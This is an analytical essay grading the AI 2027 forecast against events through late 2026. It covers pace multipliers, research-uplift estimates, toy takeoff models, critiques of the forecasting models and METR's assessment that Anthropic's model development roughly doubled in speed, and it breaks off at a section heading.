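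The measurements may not be precise enough to choose between the grades. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5, one of the best models of late 2025, a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at the 50% success rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Historically, the error has been about a factor of two in each direction. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) puts the current doubling time at four to four and a half months, so a factor of two equals at least four months of progress. Over the nine months, the gap between 1.04 and 0.66 is about three and a half months. Errors partly cancel when METR compares one model with another, but probably not enough to make either figure reliable.

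### Why research uplift scored so low

AI research uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up AI research, here meaning software progress as a whole. It is the most important measure in the table because the predicted explosion depends on it. Steve Newman, who writes Second Thoughts, made this argument in spring 2026, noting that the 65% headline figure came mostly from measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while uplift stood at 17%.

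Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that most of the shortfall came from a change in their estimate of where uplift had started. After they wrote the scenario, METR published a trial in which open-source developers took longer to do their work in early 2025 when they could use AI tools. Kokotajlo and Lifland's group then lowered its estimate of uplift in early 2025. Its estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the scenario.

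An example with invented numbers shows how this produces a tiny multiplier. Suppose a forecaster believes that uplift is 1.15 today and will be 1.33 in a year, a gain of 0.18. She later learns that it was really 1.00 at the start and rose to 1.18, so she predicted the rate of increase exactly. But if she measures from her old starting point of 1.15, uplift has risen by only 0.03, or 17% of the gain she expected.

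The explanation is good, and it changes how the delay should develop. Progress at 17% of the predicted speed would fall further behind every month, whereas progress at the predicted speed from a lower starting point would stay about ten months behind in the example. The forecast still missed, since the authors were wrong about how useful AI already was to researchers in April 2025, and the AI Futures Project accepts that reality is behind schedule on this measure. Neither level was well measured, because the group relied on one trial and many subjective reports. In a reply to readers, it wished for better estimates and said the scenario's grade was "arguably" too harsh.

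### The August 2026 grade

In their April update, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that over the previous three to five months AI agents had improved at coding faster than they had expected. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) later estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that actual progress was roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures they chose and how they averaged them. They used 75% as their main figure.

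The rise from 65% to 75% only partly reflects AI progress speeding up, because the AI Futures Project also changed the list of predictions it graded. It dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the embarrassing one for SWE-bench Verified, and the compute predictions for late 2025, which had gone well. It left out the computing budget of the leading Chinese company for lack of data. It also began grading uplift from publicly released AI separately from uplift inside the companies. Each change is defensible, since a current estimate of speed shouldn't rely on old results.

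Uplift still scored far below most of the other categories, again partly because of the lower starting level. The largest error was in public salience, or how much the public thinks about AI. The authors had predicted that one survey's results would rise, but they did not. Kokotajlo later agreed with a critic that this category might not belong in the average, because AI doesn't improve faster when more people worry about it. Leaving it out would have raised the grade.

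The group also compared the story's descriptions with events, and thought the section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", was very close. It found the section on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", less accurate. In that section, the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together and makes computing power a high priority, and the group believed it would have heard if that had happened. Chinese models were about seven months behind the best American ones, compared with about six in the story. OpenBrain is also secure against criminal hackers and disgruntled employees by this point in the scenario, a standard the group did not think Anthropic or OpenAI had met.

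Three months later, Lifland and colleagues concluded that the AI-driven speed-up, the category that had lowered both grades, was five months ahead of the scenario. They based this on the METR estimates that had led them back to 2027.

### How much can the multiplier tell us?

The multiplier covers only what the group predicted in numbers. Apart from the coding time horizon, most of the benchmarks the group considered important by 2026 did not exist when it wrote the scenario, so it had made no predictions for them. The average also covers only five or six categories, so a single one can move it by ten percentage points.

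The authors are also grading their own work. They were hard on themselves over uplift and in choosing to average by category, but more generous in judging most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. Some of those predictions were already true on the day of publication, as the authors admitted about a passage on how companies train models to follow written rules. They also counted AI's ability to help make biological weapons as on track, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both moved to stricter safety levels. A reader objected that these moves were precautions, and that Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out needing a stricter level. The authors conceded that they were wrong about the gap between companies. The scenario has OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind it, but the real leader was at most about two months ahead.

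Newman raised a more basic problem: high scores may not translate into useful work. In spring 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of about $60 billion, which he called crazily high for such a young technology and crazily low for systems as capable as their benchmark scores suggested. A comment under the February grade cited a supporting METR finding that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions they reviewed that had passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests. If benchmark scores overstate real ability, an average that includes them overstates the pace of progress.

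Kokotajlo and Lifland answered that revenue is evidence of real use, and that it was ahead of their forecast. This is a strong reply on the question of AI 2027's pace. AI 2027 predicted revenue as well as test scores, and customers wouldn't pay tens of billions of dollars for models that only did well on tests. Newman's point is stronger against the uplift predictions, because a company can sell a lot of useful coding help before AI does much to speed up research.

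A reader in Hamburg who works on AI adoption, and who has no connection to the authors, tried to check the scenario more broadly by tracking 53 of its predictions for about a year. In a 2026 tally, he counted 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule and 10 as on track, so 27 of the 53 had gone at least as well as predicted. He counted 4 as behind and 13 as "emerging", and it was too early to test the remaining 9.

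His tracker also shows a difference between types of prediction that the multiplier doesn't show. Most of the capability predictions were late, but several about security and government were early. In the scenario, AI becomes extremely good at hacking in early 2027, with Agent-2. Anthropic reported in spring 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws on its own, which put that prediction about a year ahead of schedule.

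The tracker is less independent than it appears, because its owner uses the AI Futures Project's own grades as one of his reference points and his main example of a late prediction is the same SWE-bench result. AI agents collect the evidence, though he approves each change of status himself. A simple count also gives minor predictions as much weight as central ones. It is odd that most capability predictions are running behind when only four of the 53 predictions carry that label, but presumably many of the late ones are among the 13 marked "emerging".

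### Two other forecasts for 2027

*Situational Awareness*, another prominent forecast, named the same year as *AI 2027*. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the 165-page essay in June 2024. It predicted AGI by 2027, computing clusters costing a trillion dollars and an AI race between the United States and China. Nobody has graded it with a pace multiplier, and the available reviews are informal. In one from March 2026, a reader had Claude check the essay's main claims and Gemini criticise the results.

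That review prematurely called revenue the essay's clearest miss. Aschenbrenner had expected AI revenue to reach an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026, and the best figure the review could find was $60 billion. But by Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion by July, so the forecast was about right for the two companies combined and too high for either alone.

Another reader rated Aschenbrenner on track about the growth of AI abilities and about how fast companies would scale up their systems and how much they would spend on them. The reader marked him wrong for expecting freely available models to fade, since the best Chinese ones were only about three to six months behind the frontier, and considered his predictions of AGI by 2027 and a US government project to build it still open. Readers disagreed most about China. Its companies had become much more competitive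 than in 2024, but several people saw little sign of the all-out national effort that the essay describes.

Anthropic gave an even earlier date, telling the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027. It meant AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written in an essay that such AI could also prove unsolved theorems, write excellent novels and work alone on tasks that take weeks. AI systems were proving unsolved theorems by late 2026, but the rest of the description is much harder to check.

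Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made Anthropic's prediction testable in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in autumn 2025. He took "powerful AI" to mean AI that could do AI research with virtually no human help, as well as most remote scientific work and the great majority of remote white-collar jobs. He would count the prediction as clearly false if AI was obviously incapable of these things at the start of July 2027. He gave it about a 6% chance of coming true, mainly because it required much faster progress than existing trends. At the time, METR's trend implied that AI would complete 16-hour tasks half the time by the end of 2026, far short of replacing an engineer.

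Anthropic had published few intermediate predictions. One was Amodei's prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code by some point between June and September 2025, which Greenblatt judged to have failed. So Greenblatt constructed a possible path to powerful AI in March 2027 by shortening the *AI 2027* timeline to 60% of its length. On this path, AI speeds up Anthropic's research engineers by a factor of 1.8 in March 2026, almost 3 in June and about 5 in September, and can do virtually all of their work by December.

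Estimates differ on whether progress kept up with Greenblatt's path. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic staff estimated that their coding had sped up by a factor of about 4, well ahead of that path. Kokotajlo, who thought such reports were probably too high, estimated a factor of 2 in August, well behind it. Greenblatt had expected a factor of about 2 only by early 2027, so even by Kokotajlo's estimate, progress was faster than Greenblatt had forecast, though slower than Anthropic's date required. By November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually every task would arrive before 2028. If it arrives in the second half of 2027, Anthropic will have missed Greenblatt's deadline by at most six months.

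## Does slow progress before a takeoff count against a fast takeoff?

The 65% grade covers a period when people still did most of the research. Slow progress in 2025 makes a late takeoff more likely, but it makes a slow takeoff more likely only if whatever slowed progress then will still slow it once AI does the research.

### A toy model

Let x be the ability of the best AI, and suppose that it grows according to

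dx/dt = r·x^(1+b)

Here dx/dt is how fast ability is rising, r sets the overall speed, and b is the strength of the feedback. The percentage growth rate is r·x^b. If b is zero, that rate is constant and growth is exponential. If b is positive, the rate rises as the AI improves, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

Dividing both sides by x^(1+b) and integrating from a starting level x0 gives x^(−b) = x0^(−b) − b·r·t. When b is positive, the right-hand side falls to zero, and x becomes infinite, at

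T = 1/(b·r·x0^b)

No real quantity becomes infinite, so T is best understood as the time by which growth must hit some limit that the equation leaves out. With b = 1, x0 = 1 and r = 1/12 per month, T is 12 months. The first doubling takes 6 months, the second 3, and the third 1.5.

If everything runs at 65% of the expected speed, r is 0.65/12 and T is 12/0.65, or about 18 months. The run-up also takes proportionally longer, so the takeoff starts late and is slow. If only the run-up is slow, perhaps because companies hired fewer researchers than expected, the equation for the takeoff doesn't change, so the takeoff starts late but still lasts 12 months.

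Errors in b matter much more than errors in r. The table keeps the starting growth rate at 1/12 per month and varies b.

| b | Length of each doubling compared with the last | x after 3 months | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.33 | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 71% | 1.31 | 24 months |
| 0.25 | 84% | 1.29 | 4 years |
| 0.1 | 93% | 1.29 | 10 years |
| 0 | 100% | 1.28 | Never |
| −0.25 | 119% | 1.27 | Never |

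After three months, ability differs by only about 5% between a world that is nine months from its limit and one that will never reach it. A forecaster who expected b to be 1 when it was really 0 would calculate a pace multiplier of 0.88 at that point, because actual ability would be 1.28, a level the forecast reached after 2.65 months. That is higher than the multiplier *AI 2027* received, even though growth in this world never accelerates. The multiplier is therefore evidence about r but, at least early on, almost no evidence about b.

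### Turning 65% into dates

In its February 2026 review, the AI Futures Project converted its grade into dates by assuming that everything would continue at the same relative pace. *AI 2027* came out at the start of April 2025 and depicts a takeoff that lasts all of 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication.

21 / 0.65 = 32.3 months, or December 2027

33 / 0.65 = 50.8 months, or June 2029

The group's published answer was that the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Its method stretches the takeoff from 12 months to about 18, as in the toy example where everything is slow. If the run-up alone were slow, the takeoff would still begin in December 2027 but end in December 2028.

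The choice of average matters about as much. At an 84% pace, the median of the individual predictions, the takeoff would run from May 2027 to July 2028. At the 75% pace the group estimated in August 2026, it would run from August 2027 to December 2028.

The group then made a further adjustment because AI companies have been buying chips and hiring researchers at rates they can't sustain, and the group expected both to slow. It set up a computer model so that the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 if chips and staff kept growing at the old rates. Adding the expected slowdown moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, which made it roughly two years long. This extra delay comes from a forecast about money and hiring, and the slow progress of 2025 is not evidence for it.

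Both of the scenario's main forecasters expected a later start than these adjusted dates. Kokotajlo's median forecast was full coding automation in 2029 and a takeoff of about one year, half the adjusted length. Lifland expected coding automation in the early 2030s and a takeoff of about two years. Kokotajlo's view was closer to the case in which AI arrives late but the takeoff is still fast.

### titotal's criticism

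Real forecasting models can be as sensitive to the strength of feedback as the toy model is. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) showed this for the model behind the scenario's dates. titotal, a computational physicist, focused on the version that gave large weight to a curve in which the time horizon first doubles in 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

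That curve reaches infinity after 4.5/0.1, or 45 months, regardless of its starting value or the level required for a superhuman coder. An AI that began with a time horizon of one nanosecond would pass a requirement of a trillion years before the end of 2029. When a Reddit user changed the starting value in the full simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date was still in 2026, and the median was 2035. The 10% figure largely determined the answer, but the original model included no uncertainty about it.

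titotal also fitted two curves to METR's measurements, each with three adjustable numbers. They matched the eleven data points about equally well. One reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other reached a few months.

Another criticism was that the model overstated how much AI was already speeding up research. Running the model's equation backwards, titotal found that it implied AI's help had made AI progress about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Nikola Jurkovic, one of the model's creators, had estimated the speedup from AI tools during 2022–2024 at only 3% to 30%. The equation matches the lower figure only if a superhuman coder would speed up algorithmic research by a factor of just 1.17 or so.

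Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that a useful forecast has to include important factors even where nobody has good data on them, and that theirs was still the least bad model available. They found titotal's alternative curve less plausible than their own. They argued that anyone who accepted the rest of the model should give superhuman coders more than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, even if they were certain that doubling times would not shorten by themselves. A revised version of their model had medians of 2029 and 2030, with a chance of roughly 25% to 40% by the end of 2027. Lifland agreed that its many freely chosen numbers were a reason to distrust the forecast.

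The reply reasonably defends building such a model, but it doesn't refute titotal's main point. The data could not show which curve was right, so the early date depended mostly on the forecasters' judgement. That is a reason to be less confident about 2027, but it isn't evidence that a takeoff would be slow, because a curve that fits the past badly can be wrong in either direction.

### The AI Futures Model

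In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its old model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which simulates both the run-up to takeoff and the takeoff itself in three stages.

The first stage ends with the Automated Coder (AC), which could replace a leading company's entire coding staff. To estimate when AC will arrive, the model extends METR's time-horizon trend and adjusts for slower growth in chips and staff, AI's help with research, and doublings that get easier as tasks get longer. The second stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which also matches the best human researchers in "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results. In the third stage, AI improves itself without needing human researchers. It reaches the level of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top experts at virtually every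 cognitive task, and may go on to superintelligence.

With both models set to their median parameters, the new one forecast a superhuman coder in December 2031. The old one had forecast it in January 2027, or in September 2028 if doublings did not get easier. The group broke down the larger gap, about five years, as follows.

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates, mostly of how time horizons grow | 1 year |
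| Less help from AI before it can take over coding | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 year |

About 0.6 years of the delay in the forecast came from time horizons growing more slowly than the old median estimates. Most of the rest came from finding mistakes or omissions. Slow progress in 2025 could therefore justify only a small part of the delay.

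The old model's most important mistake was about diminishing returns. It assumed that if AI doubled the speed of software research, software would keep improving twice as fast for as long as that help lasted. But faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Lifland gave AXRP an extreme example, in which an AI could speed up today's research a million times but would make hardly any progress if its software were already close to the best possible. The model also had a bug that made AI too helpful too early.

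This correction affects the takeoff as well as the date. In the new model, the fastest takeoffs usually depend on research taste, and Lifland described the condition for them using two numbers, M and β. Each tenfold gain in software efficiency improves the AI's taste enough to multiply research effort by 10^M, but achieving it takes 10^β times as much accumulated research. Growth accelerates by itself if M is greater than β.

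The condition fits the toy model if x is research effort. Accumulated research R then grows at the rate x, and x is proportional to R^(M/β), which gives the toy equation with b = 1 − β/M. The AI Futures Project's median estimates made β/M about 1.27, so b was about −0.27 and each doubling would take 20% longer than the last. In its old model, each doubling took roughly 0.7 times as long as the one before, so b was about 0.5. The change came mainly because the group lowered its estimate of how fast AI's research taste improves. It based the new estimate on how quickly AI had passed through the range of human ability in other fields.

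A negative b doesn't rule out a takeoff in the full model, because companies keep adding chips and AI also gets better at coding. Some simulations went from SAR to superintelligence in months, while in others the acceleration faded until more chips arrived. In 38% of simulations, improvements in taste alone were enough to make each doubling faster than the last.

With Lifland's estimates, the model gave a 26% chance of going from AC to superintelligence in under a year and a 43% chance of under three years. He raised these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, mainly because the model left out AI's ability to design and manufacture better hardware and to automate the wider economy. He later told AXRP that the transition had roughly a one-in-five chance of taking more than ten years. Kokotajlo also shifted some probability towards faster takeoffs, but said he trusted the model even less about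 takeoff than about timelines.

### Why a slow run-up could mean a slow takeoff

The best reason to link the speeds of AI progress before and during a takeoff is that both may depend on how much extra ability AI will gain from a given amount of computing power and research, which nobody knows. If the gain is smaller than expected, coding automation will come later, and the steps from there to superintelligence will probably be slower too. Lifland told AXRP that this was why he considered the two speeds "quite correlated".

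The group's simulations suggest how strong this connection is. In 17% of them, taste alone would have made doublings shorten at least as sharply as in the old model. Among the simulations that reached a superhuman coder in 2027, the share was 35%. Reaching that milestone in 2027 would therefore be good evidence for a strong feedback loop, while missing it would be much weaker evidence against one. For example, if a tenth of the simulations reached it in 2027, the share among the rest would be 15%, only slightly below the overall 17%.

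A more specific argument is that bottlenecks limit how much AI can speed up research. AI researchers need to test their ideas, and large tests take a lot of computing power. If researchers spend a fifth of a project waiting for experiments they can't hurry, doing everything else instantly makes the project only five times as fast. Lifland recalled that in the new model, even unlimited coding labour would make research only about 15 times as fast, because the company would still have the same chips and the same judgement about which experiments to run.

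A milder version of this bottleneck slows growth without capping it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats labour and experiment compute as contributing about equally to the discovery of better algorithms. If the supply of chips is fixed, the rate of discovery is then proportional to the square root of labour, so doubling the rate takes four times the labour and multiplying it by ten takes a hundred times. Keeping up the faster rate takes more and more labour, because each discovery is harder than the last.

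Some steps also have to happen in order. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project's model ignored the time it takes to train a new AI after someone finds a better algorithm. Lifland and colleagues then added this delay, which made the modelled takeoff somewhat slower. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, thought there might be similar delays that nobody had noticed, so he gave a 25% chance that some such delay would make the step from AC to TED-AI take at least six months.

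People with long timelines already doubt the step from SAR to TED-AI, and data from outside AI research could be a bottleneck there. Learning to manage a factory or treat patients, for instance, may require slow feedback from the world. The AI Futures Model is weak here because it assumes that data improves in step with algorithms, and its creators call their conversion from research ability to general ability very rough.

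All these bottlenecks are plausible, but slow progress in 2025 doesn't show that any of them was the cause. The low score for AI research uplift is consistent with a shortage of experiment compute, but a simpler explanation is that the forecasters had overestimated uplift at the start. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement), METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

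### Why a late takeoff could still be fast

Before AI can do research by itself, progress depends mostly on people, money and chips. A shortage of good researchers could slow progress at first, then stop mattering once AI can replace them. A missing technique could have the same effect. Kokotajlo considered it plausible that current AI lacks efficient ways to learn from little data or to keep learning on the job, and that AI might automate most AI research without either. In that case, he expected the missing advances to follow soon after research sped up, so progress would be disappointing for years and then very fast.

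Kokotajlo also suspected that a delay could make the takeoff faster. In his own model, late timelines went with slow takeoffs, but he wasn't sure this was right, because "vast amounts of compute" would accumulate in the meantime. Suppose that a year's delay triples the supply of chips and that r rises with the square root of computing power. A 12-month takeoff would then take about seven months. The argument is weaker if AI is late because each gain in ability takes more computing power than expected. In that case, AI would need the extra chips just to make up the shortfall.

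Some bottlenecks may also ease once AI can do the work. Lifland pointed out that companies with an enormous supply of AI researchers could switch to research that uses more thought and fewer experiments. AI could also design better chips and help build more of them. Halstead thought accounting for this would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely. Hardware takes time to build, so these improvements would do more to shorten a takeoff of many years than one of a few months.

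The 65% grade is weak evidence against a fast takeoff. If the slow pace had carried over in full, a one-year takeoff would have taken 18 months. That is too long to count as fast under a strict one-year limit, but much faster than the gradual change most sceptics expect. The case for a takeoff lasting many years depends on b and needs evidence about feedback and bottlenecks, which the grade doesn't provide.

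### Telling the possibilities apart

The most direct evidence would be how long each successive doubling takes once AI is doing most of the research. An observer would have to measure overall progress, not just coding speed, and subtract the effect of buying more chips. With the numbers used earlier, three possible worlds would look like this.

| World | First doubling | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|
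| Only the start was late (b = 1) | 6 months | 3 months |
| Everything runs at 65% (b = 1) | 9.2 months | 4.6 months |
| Expected initial speed, weak feedback (b = −0.25) | 9.1 months | 10.8 months |

The first doubling would show whether the takeoff had only started late. It could not distinguish an 18-month takeoff from one that was already fading, because progress would be almost the same in both cases after nine months. The second doubling would clearly separate those two cases, but if the takeoff had only started late, nine of its twelve months would be over by then.

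Tests of research taste could provide an earlier clue. Researchers could ask successive AI models to predict experimental results and measure how fast they improve relative to human experts, which would be direct evidence about M. With β unchanged, M would have to be about 27% above the December 2025 median for doublings to start getting faster through taste alone. Lifland told AXRP that essentially nobody had publicly studied how fast AI research taste improves. By August 2026 he had seen early results from one such test, by P-Zero Research, and had raised his estimate of the rate from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale. Kokotajlo was already using 3.

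## Has AI begun to speed up AI research as the forecasts said?

AI has probably begun to speed up AI research at Anthropic. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the difference. The estimate has a wide margin of error, and outsiders can't see most of the key evidence behind it.

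### How METR measured the speedup

From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. Anthropic had also offered a job to one member of the team, who turned it down, and a colleague without a conflict of interest reviewed the work.

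The evaluators saw scores for models that Anthropic had not released, but they did not try those models or ask to. Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that dating each model from the day most Anthropic employees could first use it puts unreleased and released models on the same timeline. That day also matters for the feedback loop, because a model can start helping to build its successor as soon as the staff have it, even if it is never released.

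METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines many benchmarks into one scale by estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability, so researchers can compare an old model that struggled with easy tests to a new one that gets nearly perfect scores on them. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

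Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though a factor near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Their conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, where the goal is clear and someone can grade the result. AP (2026) summarized it more broadly, saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

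### The range around 1.9

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in the models' scores. AECI has no natural unit like metres or hours, so comparing a rise from 140 to 150 with a rise from 150 to 160 requires assumptions about how easy and hard tasks are spaced. Under other assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any speedup, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

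The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, in which case some of the later growth was only catching up and 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the trend for Anthropic's models alone may be the better guide.

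One large jump could also look like faster growth. Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump in Anthropic's scores at Claude Mythos and growth at the old pace otherwise. The unreleased models make that explanation hard to maintain, and including the newest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew the graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate matched the scores quite well. On that reading, growth still sped up, but by about 30% less. The distinction matters because the feedback loop requires the growth rate itself to rise, and a one-time jump doesn't raise it.

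Public models provide weaker evidence in the same direction. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That was above the trend for reasoning models before OpenAI's Astra. A single score above the trend is equally consistent with a lasting acceleration and a one-off jump.

### How much of the speedup comes from AI?

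METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speedup by October 2026, but said this estimate was substantially uncertain. Other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025.

The interviews show how AI might have had this effect. Brinsa reports that one researcher remembered people skipping some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. With AI, they tried far more ideas. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI had contributed. At this stage AI mostly helped people do research. It could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, though researchers described some early signs that this might soon change.

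Nobody outside can check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it withheld the information because it could help other developers speed up. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind METR's finding of no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

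Anthropic's own estimates were similar. In August the company published a document saying that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The agreement between METR and Anthropic is somewhat reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than two independent measurements would be, because both worked from Anthropic's data.

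### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on the people doing the research. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explained the reasoning the day after it came out.

Cotra first separates software from hardware. A model's ability depends on how much computing power goes into training it and how efficiently its software uses that power. Training compute was growing no faster than before, so software had to supply all the extra progress. If compute and software each used to add one unit of progress a year, software must now add three to double the total from two units to four, a factor of 3. If software used to add two units for every one from compute, the factor is 2.5. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable, but uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

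She calculates that making software progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour, because in her model the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour when experiment compute is held fixed.

Finally, Cotra allows for discoveries getting harder, so the uplift from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. She estimates that after several months, the necessary uplift is about 10.

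Cotra means a speedup like giving each researcher at Anthropic ten days for every day that passes outside. Having ten times as many researchers would usually help less, because ten people working together rarely get ten times as much done as one. She doubts that the company could have sped up its research this much no matter how many people it hired.

Errors in the starting figure grow quickly in this calculation. If compute and software used to contribute equally, her first two steps turn an overall speedup of 1.3 into a labour uplift of 2.6, a speedup of 2 into 9, and a speedup of 3 into 25. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3, so the tenfold figure is very uncertain.

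Informal polls of Anthropic's staff add little evidence that AI has sped up AI research, though Cotra found it striking that the staff reported an uplift of about 12x. They answered with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treated the results as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Someone can also be 12 times faster at the tasks they give to AI without finishing the whole project 12 times sooner.

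### The forecasts return to 2027

On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI had sped up overall progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. METR's figures give roughly the same result, since 80% of a 90% increase is a 72% increase. Lifland and colleagues concluded that the AI-driven speedup was five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

This is consistent with the scenario's own numbers, which describe software progress alone. In the scenario, AI makes software progress 1.5 times as fast by early 2026 and 1.9 times as fast by the end of the year. By the first step of Cotra's argument, overall progress is 1.7 times as fast only when software progress is about 2 to 2.4 times as fast, which the scenario does not reach until after 2026.

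Hardly anyone had expected this. Kokotajlo, whose August forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had given it less than a 4% chance. Greenblatt, whose forecasts had been well below Anthropic's, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

The group's dates had been getting earlier since the spring. The table gives the main medians, except in the last row, where the authors gave a likely year.

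| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

The forecasts are hard to compare directly because they use different milestones. An Automated Coder comes before AGI, so the delay during 2025 was larger than the first two rows show. The move in November 2026 was also larger than it looks, because a Superhuman AI Researcher comes after an Automated Coder. In August, Lifland had given an Automated Coder only a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027.

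Different evidence caused each of the 2026 revisions. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues responded mainly to faster growth in coding time horizons. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one.

By August, Lifland and colleagues preferred a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at that time, that uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If uplift was instead 10 by November 2026, as Cotra's calculation suggests for research labour in general, the same formula gives April 2027.

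For the November update, Lifland and colleagues compared several ways of forecasting a Superhuman AI Researcher. Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's graph of the share of its research automated by AI gave late 2027, and extending staff reports of labour uplift gave mid-2028. They also took the simulations from their AI Futures Model that had a speedup of about 1.7 in November 2026, which gave a median of February 2027.

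The methods agree fairly well, but they share much of the same evidence from Anthropic, so an error in that evidence could shift several of their results at once. The filtering also has a weakness, because it treats 1.7 as a known fact. Suppose someone gave a 4% chance to a speedup that large and then read a report that was five times as likely to appear if the speedup was real. Their probability should rise to about 17%. The report would have to be more than twenty times as likely for the probability to pass 50%. METR's evidence may be that strong, especially the redacted part, but a range of 1.1 to 2.9 does not suggest so to outside readers. Still, a model that gave such a low chance to a result so close to Anthropic's own estimate was probably wrong somewhere, and the authors began looking for its mistakes.

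The forecasters' final estimates assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Each forecaster thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and their estimates of the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. The METR assessment was the biggest reason for these estimates.

### Christiano and Mowshowitz

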